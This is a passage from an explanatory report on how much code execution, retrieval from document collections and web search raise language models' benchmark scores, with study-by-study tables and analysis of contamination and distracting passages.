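The percent sign gives the remainder after division. The program tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until all three conditions hold, and prints 689. A model could do the same search in words, but it would have to write out 689 checks. Even if it got each check right 99.9% of the time, it would have only about a 50% chance of getting them all right.

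*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a prompting method. The prompt contains a few solved problems in which each step of the reasoning is a line of Python. The model writes a similar program for the new problem, and a Python interpreter runs it to produce the answer, so the model does none of the arithmetic. On GSM8K, this raised Codex's score from 65.6% with an ordinary chain of thought to 72.0%, a gain of 6.4 points, compared with the 2.3 points the calculator had added.

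Gao and colleagues then made the arithmetic harder by creating GSM-Hard, which replaces one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex's score fell to 23.1% with a chain of thought, but only to 61.2% with programs. So code added 38 points on these questions, although they require the same reasoning as the originals. In 16 of the 25 pairs of ordinary and large-number questions that Gao and colleagues compared, the model wrote nearly the same reasoning for both versions, which suggests that its errors on the harder version came from the arithmetic rather than from misreading the question. The gains on GSM8K are small partly because half of its numbers are integers from 0 to 8.

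Gao and colleagues tested whether writing a program also helps by making the reasoning more orderly. They had Codex write the program and then predict its output without running it. Codex scored 23.2% on GSM8K this way, compared with 72.0% with the interpreter and 65.6% with ordinary reasoning, so most of the gain came from running the code.

The score also depends on how the model writes the program. Gao and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names, such as "money_left", with single letters. This doesn't change how the code runs, but the score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for a chain of thought. Adding comments that explained each line brought it back to 69.0%. The names and comments seem to help the model keep track of what each number means, as a chain of thought does. The model also has to be good at writing code. An early version of GPT-3 scored lower with programs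 than with ordinary reasoning, while two later versions scored higher with programs.

### Which problems gained most?

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, developed almost the same method independently and tested it on more kinds of questions. They also had the program call SymPy, a Python library that solves equations symbolically. The model can therefore describe an unknown interest rate, for instance, and leave the algebra to the library. Their results allow a direct comparison between a calculator and a program, and between Codex and the much stronger GPT-4:

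| Benchmark | Codex, chain of thought | Codex, with calculator | Codex, with program | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 92.0% | 97.2% |
| SVAMP | 76.4% | 77.0% | 85.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| AQuA | 45.3% | 45.3% | 54.1% | 72.4% | 84.4% |
| FinQA | 40.4% | not tested | 64.5% | 58.2% | 74.0% |

Programs helped most on FinQA, a set of questions about companies' financial reports, which often contain numbers in the millions. Codex gained 24.1 points, even though Chen and colleagues accepted slightly inexact answers from the chain of thought to allow for rounding. They attribute the calculator's weak results to its rigid method, which corrects equations after the model has finished and misses many errors.

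On AQuA, code raised Codex's score by 8.8 points and GPT-4's by 12.0. On GSM8K, GPT-4 gained fewer points than Codex (5.2 against 8.5), but code removed 65% of its errors, compared with 23% of Codex's. This is probably because GPT-4 set up more problems correctly, so a larger share of its mistakes were ones an interpreter could fix. An aid can therefore become more effective as models improve, until they make few errors without it. On SVAMP, GPT-4 already scored 97.0% without code, which left at most 3 points to gain.

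Chen and colleagues sorted the AQuA problems by type to see where Codex's gains came from. Programs helped most with linear and polynomial equations, symbolic algebra, counting problems and problems that repeat a calculation many times. As an example of the last type, they note that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of completing 50 additions without an error. Programs made little difference in geometry, probability or plain arithmetic. The arithmetic in those problems was probably easy enough for Codex to do unaided.

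When code handled the arithmetic, nearly all the remaining errors came from misreading the document or setting up the problem incorrectly. Chen and colleagues read 198 wrong answers to numerical questions from TAT-QA, another financial benchmark, that Codex had tried to solve with a program. In 47% the program used the wrong values from the document, in 33% its logic was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct answers that had been marked wrong.

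### GPT-4 with code on competition mathematics

In the early experiments, the model could write only one program per problem and never saw its output. OpenAI's GPT-4 Code Interpreter, released in 2023, could write code, run it, read the result and continue reasoning, or try again if the code failed or the result looked implausible. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, tested it on MATH and reached 84.3%. Steinhardt's median forecast for June 2023 had been 73%. The 84.3% result came shortly after that deadline, in August, and whether a score with tools should count is open to dispute.

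The 84.3% combines three things:

| Method | Score on MATH | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without code | 42.2% | |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter | 69.7% | +27.5 |
| With code to check the answer | 73.5% | +3.9 |
| With a weighted vote over 16 solutions | 84.3% | +10.8 |

The 27.5 points are an upper estimate of what code added, because the two scores come from different versions of GPT-4 and the baseline is low. With a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 scored 50.4% without code, which would reduce the gain to 19.3 points. In the cleanest comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only Code Interpreter and told it to use either no code or exactly one block. Allowing the one block added 6.9 points, close to what Gao and colleagues had found for Codex on GSM8K. With no restrictions, the model ran code several times per problem and scored noticeably higher still, especially on the harder problems.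 Zhou and colleagues credit this partly to shorter pieces of code between reasoning steps and partly to the model's ability to correct its work after seeing an error.

Adding the checking step only required a new prompt, which asked the model to verify its answer with the code interpreter. The model then wrote a second piece of code to test its answer and labelled the answer true, false or uncertain. If the answer was labelled false, the model normally revised its solution and checked again. In the remainder problem above, the check would divide 689 by 7, 9 and 11 and compare the remainders with those in the question. This takes one line of code and would catch a wrong answer however the model had found it.

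In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the model's score rose by 3.9 points when it checked its answers with code and fell by 0.4 points when it checked them in ordinary language. Running code gives the model new information, because the output can contradict what it has written. Checking with code added 8.4 points in number theory, where a program can often substitute the answer back into the question, but only 0.6 points in geometry. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the gain in geometry was small because the problems often depend on diagrams.

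The largest of the later gains, 10.8 points, came from voting. The model solved each problem 16 times, and solutions that had passed its own check counted for more than those that were uncertain or had failed. The checks were useful for weighting the vote because, on average, about 96% of the solutions that the model labelled true were correct. The gain combines the benefit of making 16 attempts with the benefit of weighting them, so it mainly reflects sampling rather than code.

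Code mattered less on easier tests. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 92.0% with a chain of thought and 92.9% with Code Interpreter. On the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, the scores were 82.7% and 86.8%, and adding the checks and the vote raised the second score only to 87.0%. Those subjects make up a third of the test, so the 4.1-point gain from Code Interpreter adds about 1.4 points on MMLU overall. Steinhardt had expected about 3 points from all science-specific methods, including calculators.

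### Training models to reason with code

Prompting relies on what a model already knows about using an interpreter. Developers have since trained models specifically to use one. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes ToRA as the pioneer of this approach in mathematics. A later system, START, inserted hints at random points in a reasoning model's chain of thought to prompt it to write code, so some hints probably came where code was of little use.

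Reinforcement learning removes the need to choose those points in advance. The model attempts a problem many times and can write and run code during each attempt. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that led to correct ones. If running code at a certain point tends to help, the model gradually does it more often. ReTool and ToRL applied this method to mathematics in 2025, and SimpleTIR extended it to models that had no earlier training in following instructions or using tools. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) cites more recent work in which rewards for correct final answers improved the models' use of the interpreter and their mathematical reasoning.

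Training a model with an interpreter can be unstable because the program's output, which the model did not write, interrupts its chain of thought. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that, after training, models that used code wrote shorter solutions than models that reasoned at length in words, and typically outlined the whole solution briefly before writing any code. It also reports that code that ran but contained a logical mistake could lower performance, while code that failed to run sometimes helped because the error message led the model to reconsider. Geometry again gained the least of the four types of problem.

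Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that this training gives models new abilities rather than only making existing ones more reliable, because an interpreter lets a model reach solutions it otherwise could not. They start from a theorem that reinforcement learning without tools can't discover a solution the original model would never write, because it only changes the probabilities of solutions the model already produces. Researchers call this limit the "invisible leash".

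Lin and Xu define a model's reachable solutions as those whose probability is at least some small threshold ε. They then consider a problem whose solution includes the output of a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns an unpredictable string of m binary digits for each input. A model that can call the function gets the string for certain. A model without access has to guess, so its probability of writing the solution is

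q = p × 2<sup>−m</sup>,

where p is the probability for the model with access. At 20 digits, q is already about a million times smaller than p. For a long enough string, q falls below ε while p stays above it, so only the model with the tool can reach the solution. A model with the tool can also ignore it and write anything that the other model could, so it loses nothing.

The proof is valid, but it describes mathematics benchmarks poorly, because a model can in principle reason its way to every answer on them. Lin and Xu's second argument, about length, is more relevant. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, and no more if the range grows to a billion. If the model works in words instead, the length grows with the number of checks. Even at ten tokens per check, ten million checks would take 100 million tokens, far more than a model can write in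 one answer. For any limit on length, some searches are large enough that they fit within it as code but not as text.

This argument is about methods, but benchmarks score answers. A text-only model can't search ten million cases, but it may find a shortcut that makes the search unnecessary, such as the number 693 in the remainder problem. Code helps most when a model can describe the search but can't find the shortcut, so models that are better at math need it less often.

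Lin and Xu also compared trained models on competition problems. They measured how many problems each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts, which is a better test of what a model can solve than its score from a single attempt. The model with an interpreter clearly did better than the text-only model, even on problems that required abstract insight and looked unsuited to computation. It used the interpreter for much more than a calculator could do. In some solutions it used reasoning to reduce a problem to a form that a program could handle, and in others it ran small experiments to look for a pattern or test a guess.

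### Where the gain stands in 2026

By mid-2026, leading models were so good at mathematics that code made little difference on some of the hardest tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives results with and without tools on ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level questions drawn from the abstracts of recent papers. The benchmark adds new questions every month, which makes it less likely that they were in a model's training data. On the 49 questions from June 2026, the model scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them. It attempted each question four times in each condition, so the difference is one correct answer out of 196.

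With so few questions, the true gain could still be several points. But about 9% of the attempts without tools were wrong, and access to tools barely reduced that share. If careless calculation had caused many of those errors, code should have helped more.

Tools could not have raised Claude Opus 5's score on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, because it earned full marks without them. Anthropic had the model write four proofs for each of the six problems, with a limit of 256,000 tokens. A panel of three AI models judged all 24 proofs correct. Human experts then graded one proof per problem and gave each full marks, for a total of 42 out of 42. The cutoff for a gold medal was 29. Code also can't easily supply the proofs the olympiad requires, because checking even the first million cases of a claim doesn't prove that it holds for all of them.

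Tools remain far more useful when the question is about an image. Chartography is a benchmark of specialised charts, such as wind roses, contour maps and the survival curves used in medicine, and it accepts answers within a range that experts set for each chart. GDP.pdf contains 100 tasks based on professional documents, and its score is the average share of an expert's criteria that the answers meet. In BenchCAD, the model sees pictures of a machine part from several angles and writes code that reproduces it in three dimensions. The score there is the volume that the two shapes share, divided by the total volume that they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. For these three tests, Anthropic gave the models a computer with the files and standard software on it, plus a tool for cropping images:

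| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography, without tools | 17.0% | 36.0% | 29.6% |
| Chartography, with tools | 75.0% | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| GDP.pdf, without tools | 77.5% | 81.8% | 83.4% |
| GDP.pdf, with tools | 84.8% | 87.3% | 85.5% |
| BenchCAD, without tools | 0.277 | 0.378 | 0.366 |
| BenchCAD, with tools | 0.521 | 0.678 | 0.821 |

The three tests use different measures, so only scores on the same test are comparable. On Chartography, tools raised Claude Opus 5's score by 53.4 points and removed about three-quarters of its errors. Instead of estimating a value by eye from the whole chart, a model with tools can crop and enlarge the relevant part and use code to measure where a line falls between two marks on an axis. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of code from that of cropping.

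On GDP.pdf, tools added 7.3 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 2.1 for Claude Opus 5. The gap narrowed because the newer model did much better without tools and only slightly better with them. Anthropic's earlier results on this test were too low because its software had cut off PDFs longer than 100 pages, and fixing that raised the scores significantly.

The trend is the opposite on BenchCAD, where tools added 0.244 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.455 for Claude Opus 5, even though the newer model started from a higher score. Tools let a model build the part, compare it with the original pictures and correct the code, rather than having to get every dimension right without seeing the part its code produces. As with GPT-4 on AQuA, the stronger model made better use of the same aid.

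Tools can also be cheaper than more reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 scored much higher on Chartography and BenchCAD with tools than with extended thinking alone, at the same cost or less. On Humanity's Last Exam, the tools included web search as well as code, so the gain there is weak evidence of how much code adds by itself.

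## How much does retrieval from a fixed document collection add?

Retrieving passages from a fixed collection has raised the MMLU scores of small and mid-sized models by about 3 to 16 points, depending on the model, its training and the collection. Retrieval has added far more on some tests that ask only for a fact. For the strong reasoning models tested in 2026, general collections did little. They changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on a set of graduate-level science questions by between −1 and +2 points, and irrelevant text lowered some other models' scores on the same questions by 10 points or more.

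### How a question finds its passages

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a collection called CompactDS and searched it in a fairly standard way:

1. Split the documents into passages. CompactDS has 639 million documents, which make about 1.9 billion passages of up to 256 words.
2. Turn each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them here). A small language model called an encoder does this, and its training gives texts with related content similar vectors.
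3. Turn the question into a vector with the same encoder.
4. Find the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.
5. Rerank the best 1,000 with a slower and more accurate encoder, and keep the top three or ten.
6. Place those passages in the prompt above the question, with the best one last so that it sits next to the question. The model then answers as usual.

Step 4 measures closeness by the inner product of the two vectors, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. With vectors of only two numbers, a question at (0.9, 0.1) and a passage at (0.8, 0.2) score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, while a passage at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. The full set of vectors would take up more than 5 terabytes of memory, so Lyu and colleagues compress them to 456 gigabytes and search only the clusters nearest the question. Step 5 recovers some of the detail lost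 in compression.

A high-scoring passage is on the same subject as the question but may not contain the answer. For example, one question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, asks which of several tasks a hash table does not make faster. A hash table stores records so that a program can jump straight to the one with a given key. The answer is range search, which means finding all the records whose keys lie between two values. The top passage after step 4 was about spreading keys evenly across the table, which does not help answer the question. After step 5, it was a passage about compilers that look up names in such tables, which rules out one wrong option. Lyu and colleagues then had the language model itself rate each passage's helpfulness from 1 to 10. That brought up a textbook passage that makes the question easy when added to the prompt, because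 it states that hashing is not appropriate for finding keys in a given range.

A passage can also look right and point to a wrong answer. In one MATH problem, Michael rolls three dice, and the task is to find the probability of at least two 1s. Step 4 returned a passage in which Michael also rolls dice, but it was about the sum of two dice. The chance that two dice add up to 2, which takes two 1s, is 1/36. With three dice, the correct answer is

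3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) + (1/6)³ = 16/216 = 2/27,

which is more than twice as large. A model that borrowed the figure for two dice would get the problem wrong, even if it could have solved it unaided.

### Models trained to use retrieval

CompactDS works with a finished model, which reads the passages as ordinary text. Researchers had earlier built retrieval into training. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a DeepMind model that fetches new passages after every 64 tokens. It finds text similar to the last 64 tokens and also fetches what followed that text in the original documents, since that is a clue to what should come next. A small additional network encodes the fetched text, and extra layers in the main model combine it with the text so far.

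RETRO retrieved from a collection of up to 1.75 trillion tokens. Retrieval improved its predictions about as much as making the model ten times larger, and the benefit stayed constant from 150 million to 7 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues give a compute-equivalent gain of over 43 for memory retrieval. Both results are for next-token prediction, so they don't show how much retrieval adds to exam scores.

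Atlas, a model from Meta, did take the exam. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, trained the encoder and the language model together, so that the encoder learned to favour the passages that most raised the language model's probability of producing the right output. Atlas read 20 passages per question from Wikipedia and a collection of web pages. Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned it on example questions and compared it with a "closed-book" model of the same size, which had no passages. The table gives the gains on MMLU in points:

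| Fine-tuning examples | 770 million parameters | 3 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five per subject, separate model for each subject | 9.8 | 6.6 | 7.3 (36.1% to 43.4%) |
| Five per subject, one model for all subjects | 15.6 | 8.7 | 12.9 (43.5% to 56.4%) |
| 95,000 examples, including other datasets | 13.9 | 9.5 | 11.8 (54.0% to 65.8%) |

These large gains came in August 2022, a month after Steinhardt had given only a 20% chance that significant advances in retrieval would be applied to MMLU within a year, but they did not break the record. With five examples per subject, the largest version of Atlas scored 47.9% at best with a separate model for each subject, and 56.6% with one model for all subjects. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla more than 67%, also with five examples. Atlas came close to Chinchilla, at 66.0%, only after fine-tuning on the 95,000 examples, though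 it had less than a sixth of Chinchilla's parameters.

Izacard and colleagues also report that Atlas scored 47.9%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, which had 16 times as many parameters. Atlas's lead depended on a scoring correction as well as retrieval. To cancel out any bias toward a particular answer letter, they ran each question four times with the options in rotated positions and added up the probabilities. Without this correction, Atlas scored 43.4%, slightly less than GPT-3.

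The retrieved passages give some evidence of how retrieval helped. For about 30% of the questions, the text of the correct option appeared in the top 25 passages. Atlas got 55% of the questions right when that text was absent and 77% when it appeared more than 15 times, though questions on well-covered subjects may simply be easier. Izacard and colleagues also read the passages for 50 questions that Atlas had answered correctly. For 13 of these questions, a passage contained everything needed for the answer. For 22, the passages gave useful background, and for 14 they contained nothing of obvious use. For the remaining one, they included the question itself with its answer.

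### Why MMLU gained less than tests of facts

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested whether a much bigger collection would help finished models. Their collection, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens, most of them from general web pages. They gave the top three passages to Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Test | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in points |
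|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.1% | 77.0% | 12.9 |
| Natural Questions (questions typed into Google) | 26.6% | 34.6% | 8.0 |
| MMLU | 45.8% | 49.3% | 3.5 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 36.6% | 39.4% | 2.8 |

Small models with retrieval beat larger models without it on the first two tests, but not on MMLU or MedQA. MMLU scores did keep rising as the document collection grew.

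Retrieval helps less on exams partly because many exam questions require reasoning. A model can answer a trivia question by copying a name from the passage, and Shao and colleagues found that even weak models do this well. Pythia models, which were trained on less and lower-quality text than newer models, gained a lot on the fact tests but scored close to chance on MMLU, with or without passages.

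Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. In Fang and colleagues' breakdown by subject, retrieval added 16.9 points to their 6.4-billion-parameter model's score in high-school physics, the same as in virology. A physics passage may contain a worked solution to a similar problem, and that help has little to do with looking up facts.

The collections were also short of exam material. MassiveDS had no dedicated set of textbooks, and Shao and colleagues suspected this held back its MMLU scores. Later results support this suspicion. Lyu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with passages from one source at a time. A standard Wikipedia collection raised its MMLU-Pro score by 2.1 points, and a collection of educational texts taken from PDFs raised it by 7.6.

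Retrieval adds little when a model already knows the material. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 90.0% on MMLU's social science subjects without passages and 89.8% with them, while its score in science and mathematics rose from 74.7% to 78.6%. Retrieval helps much more on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where Fang and colleagues raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score by 72.5 points, from 1.5% to 74.0%. The same passages and reranking added 6.1 points on MMLU.

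However, Fang and colleagues' own models gained from retrieving passages in collections the models had already trained on. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) measured this effect in models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters. Retrieving text from the training data gave 72–92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text. Retrieval can therefore help even with facts in the training data, at least for models of this size.

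### What a better collection changed

Lyu and colleagues designed CompactDS to cover the same range of material as models' training text, but without the worst of it. They cut 894 billion words of web pages to 172 billion, using filters that included a score for educational value. They then added mathematics pages, academic papers, books, educational texts, computer code and discussion forums. The table shows scores without and with the top ten retrieved passages, and the change in points in brackets. Some of the MMLU and GPQA averages are calculated from scores by subject group. GPQA has 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard for non-experts even with full web access.

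| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62.1% → 69.8% (+7.7) | 32.6% → 42.8% (+10.2) | 28.6% → 31.0% (+2.4) | 13.4% → 16.3% (+2.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% → 75.3% (+6.4) | 39.8% → 53.1% (+13.3) | 29.9% → 32.4% (+2.5) | 46.9% → 55.9% (+9.0) |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.3% → 81.9% (+5.6) | 49.4% → 60.6% (+11.2) | 37.9% → 37.9% (0.0) | 56.3% → 60.3% (+4.0) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.5% → 84.3% (+2.8) | 57.8% → 65.4% (+7.6) | 61.2% → 57.2% (−4.0) | 72.3% → 77.0% (+4.7) |

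The paper's headline gains look bigger because they are relative. For example, the "33%" gain on MMLU-Pro is Llama 3.1 8B's improvement of 13.3 points divided by its original score of 39.8%. An improvement of 13.3 points is still large for a test where reasoning improves scores, and it contradicts the earlier view that simple retrieval helps only with facts.

The gains were smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion one, but much of the difference is due to the larger model's higher starting scores. On MMLU-Pro, retrieval removed 22% of the smaller model's errors and 18% of the larger one's. GPQA is the exception, but neither the small gains nor the 4-point loss there is very informative, because a score near 60% on 448 questions has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

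The quality of the collection mattered more than its size. CompactDS is much smaller than MassiveDS and needs 4% of the memory, yet it gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama a slightly higher MMLU score. The evidence for breadth of sources is weaker than Lyu and colleagues suggest when they call it critical. Across five benchmarks, the model averaged 48.3% without retrieval. With the top three passages from the fast search, it averaged 51.6% using only the mathematics pages and 52.2% using the whole collection. Removing the mathematics pages lowered the average to 51.0%, but removing one set of academic papers raised it to 53.0%. Breadth seems to help mainly because different benchmarks need different sources. On MATH, for instance, the mathematics pages alone added 5.8 points, while computer code alone lowered the score by 2.2.

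A collection's date can also affect scores. Izacard and colleagues found that Atlas scored 45.1% on Natural Questions with a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, close to when the questions were collected, and 41.3% with a copy from three years later.

Better ranking could add a good deal more. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much by picking, from 100 passages per question, the three that most raised the model's probability of the correct answer. With those passages, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 63.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 53.1% with ordinary ranking and 57.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval. A real system could not use this method, because it requires knowing the correct answer, but the result shows that the collection contained useful passages that the search often failed to put first. As more passages were added, scores levelled off at about ten, then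 fell on GPQA and MATH, where the model began to return blank answers.

Some reported gains combine retrieval with other aids. Fang and colleagues' headline figure for the 8-billion-parameter Llama is a 10.5-point rise on MMLU, from 71.6% to 82.1%. Retrieval with reranking added 6.1 of those points, and the rest came from majority voting and from varying the passages between attempts. Retrieval with reranking alone added 8.1 points on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, and 4.2 points on GPQA.

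### Keeping the questions out of the collection

A collection drawn from the web may contain the benchmark's questions. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU's questions and 32.0% of MATH-500's in widely used open training datasets. If a search returns one of those questions with its answer, the model can copy the answer without solving the question.

Most of these studies remove near-copies by comparing runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens. The overlap between a question and a text is

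J = (number of different runs found in both) / (number of different runs found in either).

RETRO's designers removed training documents that overlapped with a test document by 80% or more. Shao and colleagues also set the limit at 80% for their question-answering tests. Lyu and colleagues removed paragraphs that overlapped with a question by more than 70%, which slightly lowered scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Scores on GPQA and MATH rose, perhaps because near-copies had disrupted the model's chain of thought.

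The rule can fail to remove a paragraph that quotes a question in full. A 40-word question contains 28 runs of 13 words. A 100-word paragraph that quotes the question and then discusses the answer contains 88, including those 28. The overlap is 28/88, or 32%, which is too low for the rule to remove the paragraph. A reworded copy of the question might share no 13-word runs with the original, so it could also stay in.

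Two other checks suggest that leaked questions explain only a small part of the MMLU gains. Izacard and colleagues checked by hand questions that shared a long stretch of text with a passage, and estimated that 2.8% of MMLU had leaked into their web collection. Removing the suspect passages lowered Atlas's score from 56.4% to 55.8%, compared with its 12.9-point gain from retrieval. Fang and colleagues removed passages that shared runs of words with the questions and found almost the same gains on MMLU. The gain on MATH-500 shrank noticeably but remained substantial. Leakage is harder to prevent with live web search, because nobody can clean the whole web in advance.

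### Does retrieval still help reasoning models?

The first results showed that retrieval can also help a reasoning model, even though such a model can often work out what a smaller one would need to look up. With retrieval from CompactDS, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, rose from 58.1% to 63.1% on GPQA Diamond and from 91.0% to 93.2% on MATH-500. The GPQA Diamond gain amounts to only about ten questions, since that subset of GPQA has 198.

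In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested three stronger models and found no consistent benefit from general collections. They then tried a collection of thinking traces, the long chains of thought that an older Google model had written while solving 59,000 other problems, most of them mathematical. The table compares that collection, cut into short pieces, with CompactDS. AIME is an American high-school mathematics contest, and the test uses all 60 problems from 2025 and 2026.

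| Test and collection | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, no retrieval | 83.8% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, CompactDS | 82.8% | 67.7% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, thinking traces | 84.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| AIME, no retrieval | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| AIME, CompactDS | 88.3% | 80.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME, thinking traces | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, retrieval from CompactDS changed scores by −3.0 to 0 points, while retrieval from the traces raised them by 1.0 to 2.0 points. The traces helped much more on AIME, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 26.7 points. Rewriting them as short summaries of their key ideas raised its score further, to 83.3%. Arabzadeh and colleagues report the total gain of 30 points as a 56.3% improvement, which is again a relative figure.

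That gain may have little to do with knowledge. The models could write at most about 16,000 tokens per answer. In one example from Arabzadeh and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash started correctly but reached the limit in all eight attempts. With advice drawn from the traces, it solved the problem in seven out of eight. If many of its failures were like this, the traces helped mainly by getting it to an answer sooner, and a higher limit might have produced the same gain. GPT-5's gain of 5 points on AIME amounts to three problems. However, with the best version of the rewritten traces for each test, its average cost fell from 1.22 to 1.04 cents per question, while its average score over AIME, GPQA Diamond and a programming test rose by 4.4 points.

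### The harm from irrelevant passages

A search always returns something, even when the collection holds nothing useful. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, measured the cost by adding useless text to benchmark questions. Some of it came from random documents and some from unrelated chat conversations. They also used look-alike text, which a language model had written to resemble material relevant to the question without helping to answer it. These are the GPQA Diamond scores with a random document and with look-alike text:

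| Model | Question only | With a random document | With look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0% | 71.3% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.6% | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 75.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning version) | 66.7% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

The losses range from 2.9 to 26.8 points, so one bad passage could cancel the entire gain from a good collection. On the 2025 AIME problems, look-alike text cut DeepSeek-R1's score from 76.0% to 41.4%. With useless text present, longer chains of thought tended to be less accurate, and the models paid particular attention to that text when they answered wrongly.

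The most quoted figure from this work, a fall of up to 80%, overstates the typical damage. It is the relative drop in the harmonic mean of one small model's scores on 11 tests, and a harmonic mean is very sensitive to a single score near zero. That model's score on a customer-service test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The model's ordinary average fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative drop of 45%.

Real searches probably do less harm than text written to distract. Arabzadeh and colleagues also tried random passages, which changed the GPQA Diamond scores of the three models they tested by no more than 1 point. One of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost 7.7 points when Lee and colleagues gave it a random document. The two groups used different documents and prompts, and either could explain the gap. Fang and colleagues found that adding passages changed fewer of a model's answers than switching to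 a larger model did. They concluded that when retrieval doesn't help, it is more often because the model ignores the passages than because they mislead it.

Even so, retrieval from real collections occasionally lowered scores sharply. Passages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, cut GPT-OSS-120B's score on GPQA Diamond from 70.7% to 34.3%, while the other two models each lost less than 1 point. Since only one model's score fell so far, that model may often have failed to produce a usable answer, rather than been misinformed by the posts.

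Training can reduce the harm. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning on questions mixed with useless text. With look-alike text in the prompt, a small Qwen3 model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 20.8% to 29.5% when they rewarded only correct final answers, and to 36.8% when they also rewarded the model for identifying the useful information in its reasoning.

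## How much does live web search add, and how much of it is leaked answers?

In results published in 2026, web search and code together added between 4 and 17 points to strong models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Search helps most with short factual questions, where it more than doubled one system's score in 2025. Part of the gain comes from web pages that contain the benchmark's questions and answers. The best measurement so far covers a single website, where search systems found leaked copies of about 3% of HLE questions. The leaked copies raised the systems' overall scores by roughly half a point.

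### How a model searches the web

Retrieval from a fixed collection usually happens once, before the model begins its answer, and the question itself serves as the query. A model with web search writes its own queries and can change them after it sees the results. It works in a loop:

1. The model writes a query.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, usually with a title, an address and a short excerpt for each.
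3. The model picks a page to open, and the software adds the page's text to the model's input.
4. The model considers what it has found so far. It then searches again, opens another page, or stops and answers.

The HLE question about the small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail shows why repeated searching can help. A search for the words in the question might return only general pages about hummingbirds. If one page names the muscle around the bone, the model can search for that name and perhaps find an anatomy paper that gives the number of tendons. A single search could not do this, because the useful query depends on what the first search found.

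*WebGPT* (2021) describes an early version of this loop. OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links and quote passages before writing an answer. Contractors demonstrated browsing for the model to imitate and compared its answers so that training could favour the better ones. Current models have much the same basic actions but can take far more of them. In its tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic allowed up to 10 million tokens for one hard search question. The model cannot take in that much at once, so whenever the text reached 200,000 tokens, the software condensed the earlier material so the model could continue.

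### Short factual questions gain most

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran SimpleQA, the 4,326-question test of obscure facts, on three search agents from Perplexity, a company that sells AI search. An agent here is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searches, on its own. Perplexity lets users choose which websites an agent may search. Han and colleagues turned search off by permitting none, so they could compare the same agent with and without search while changing nothing else.

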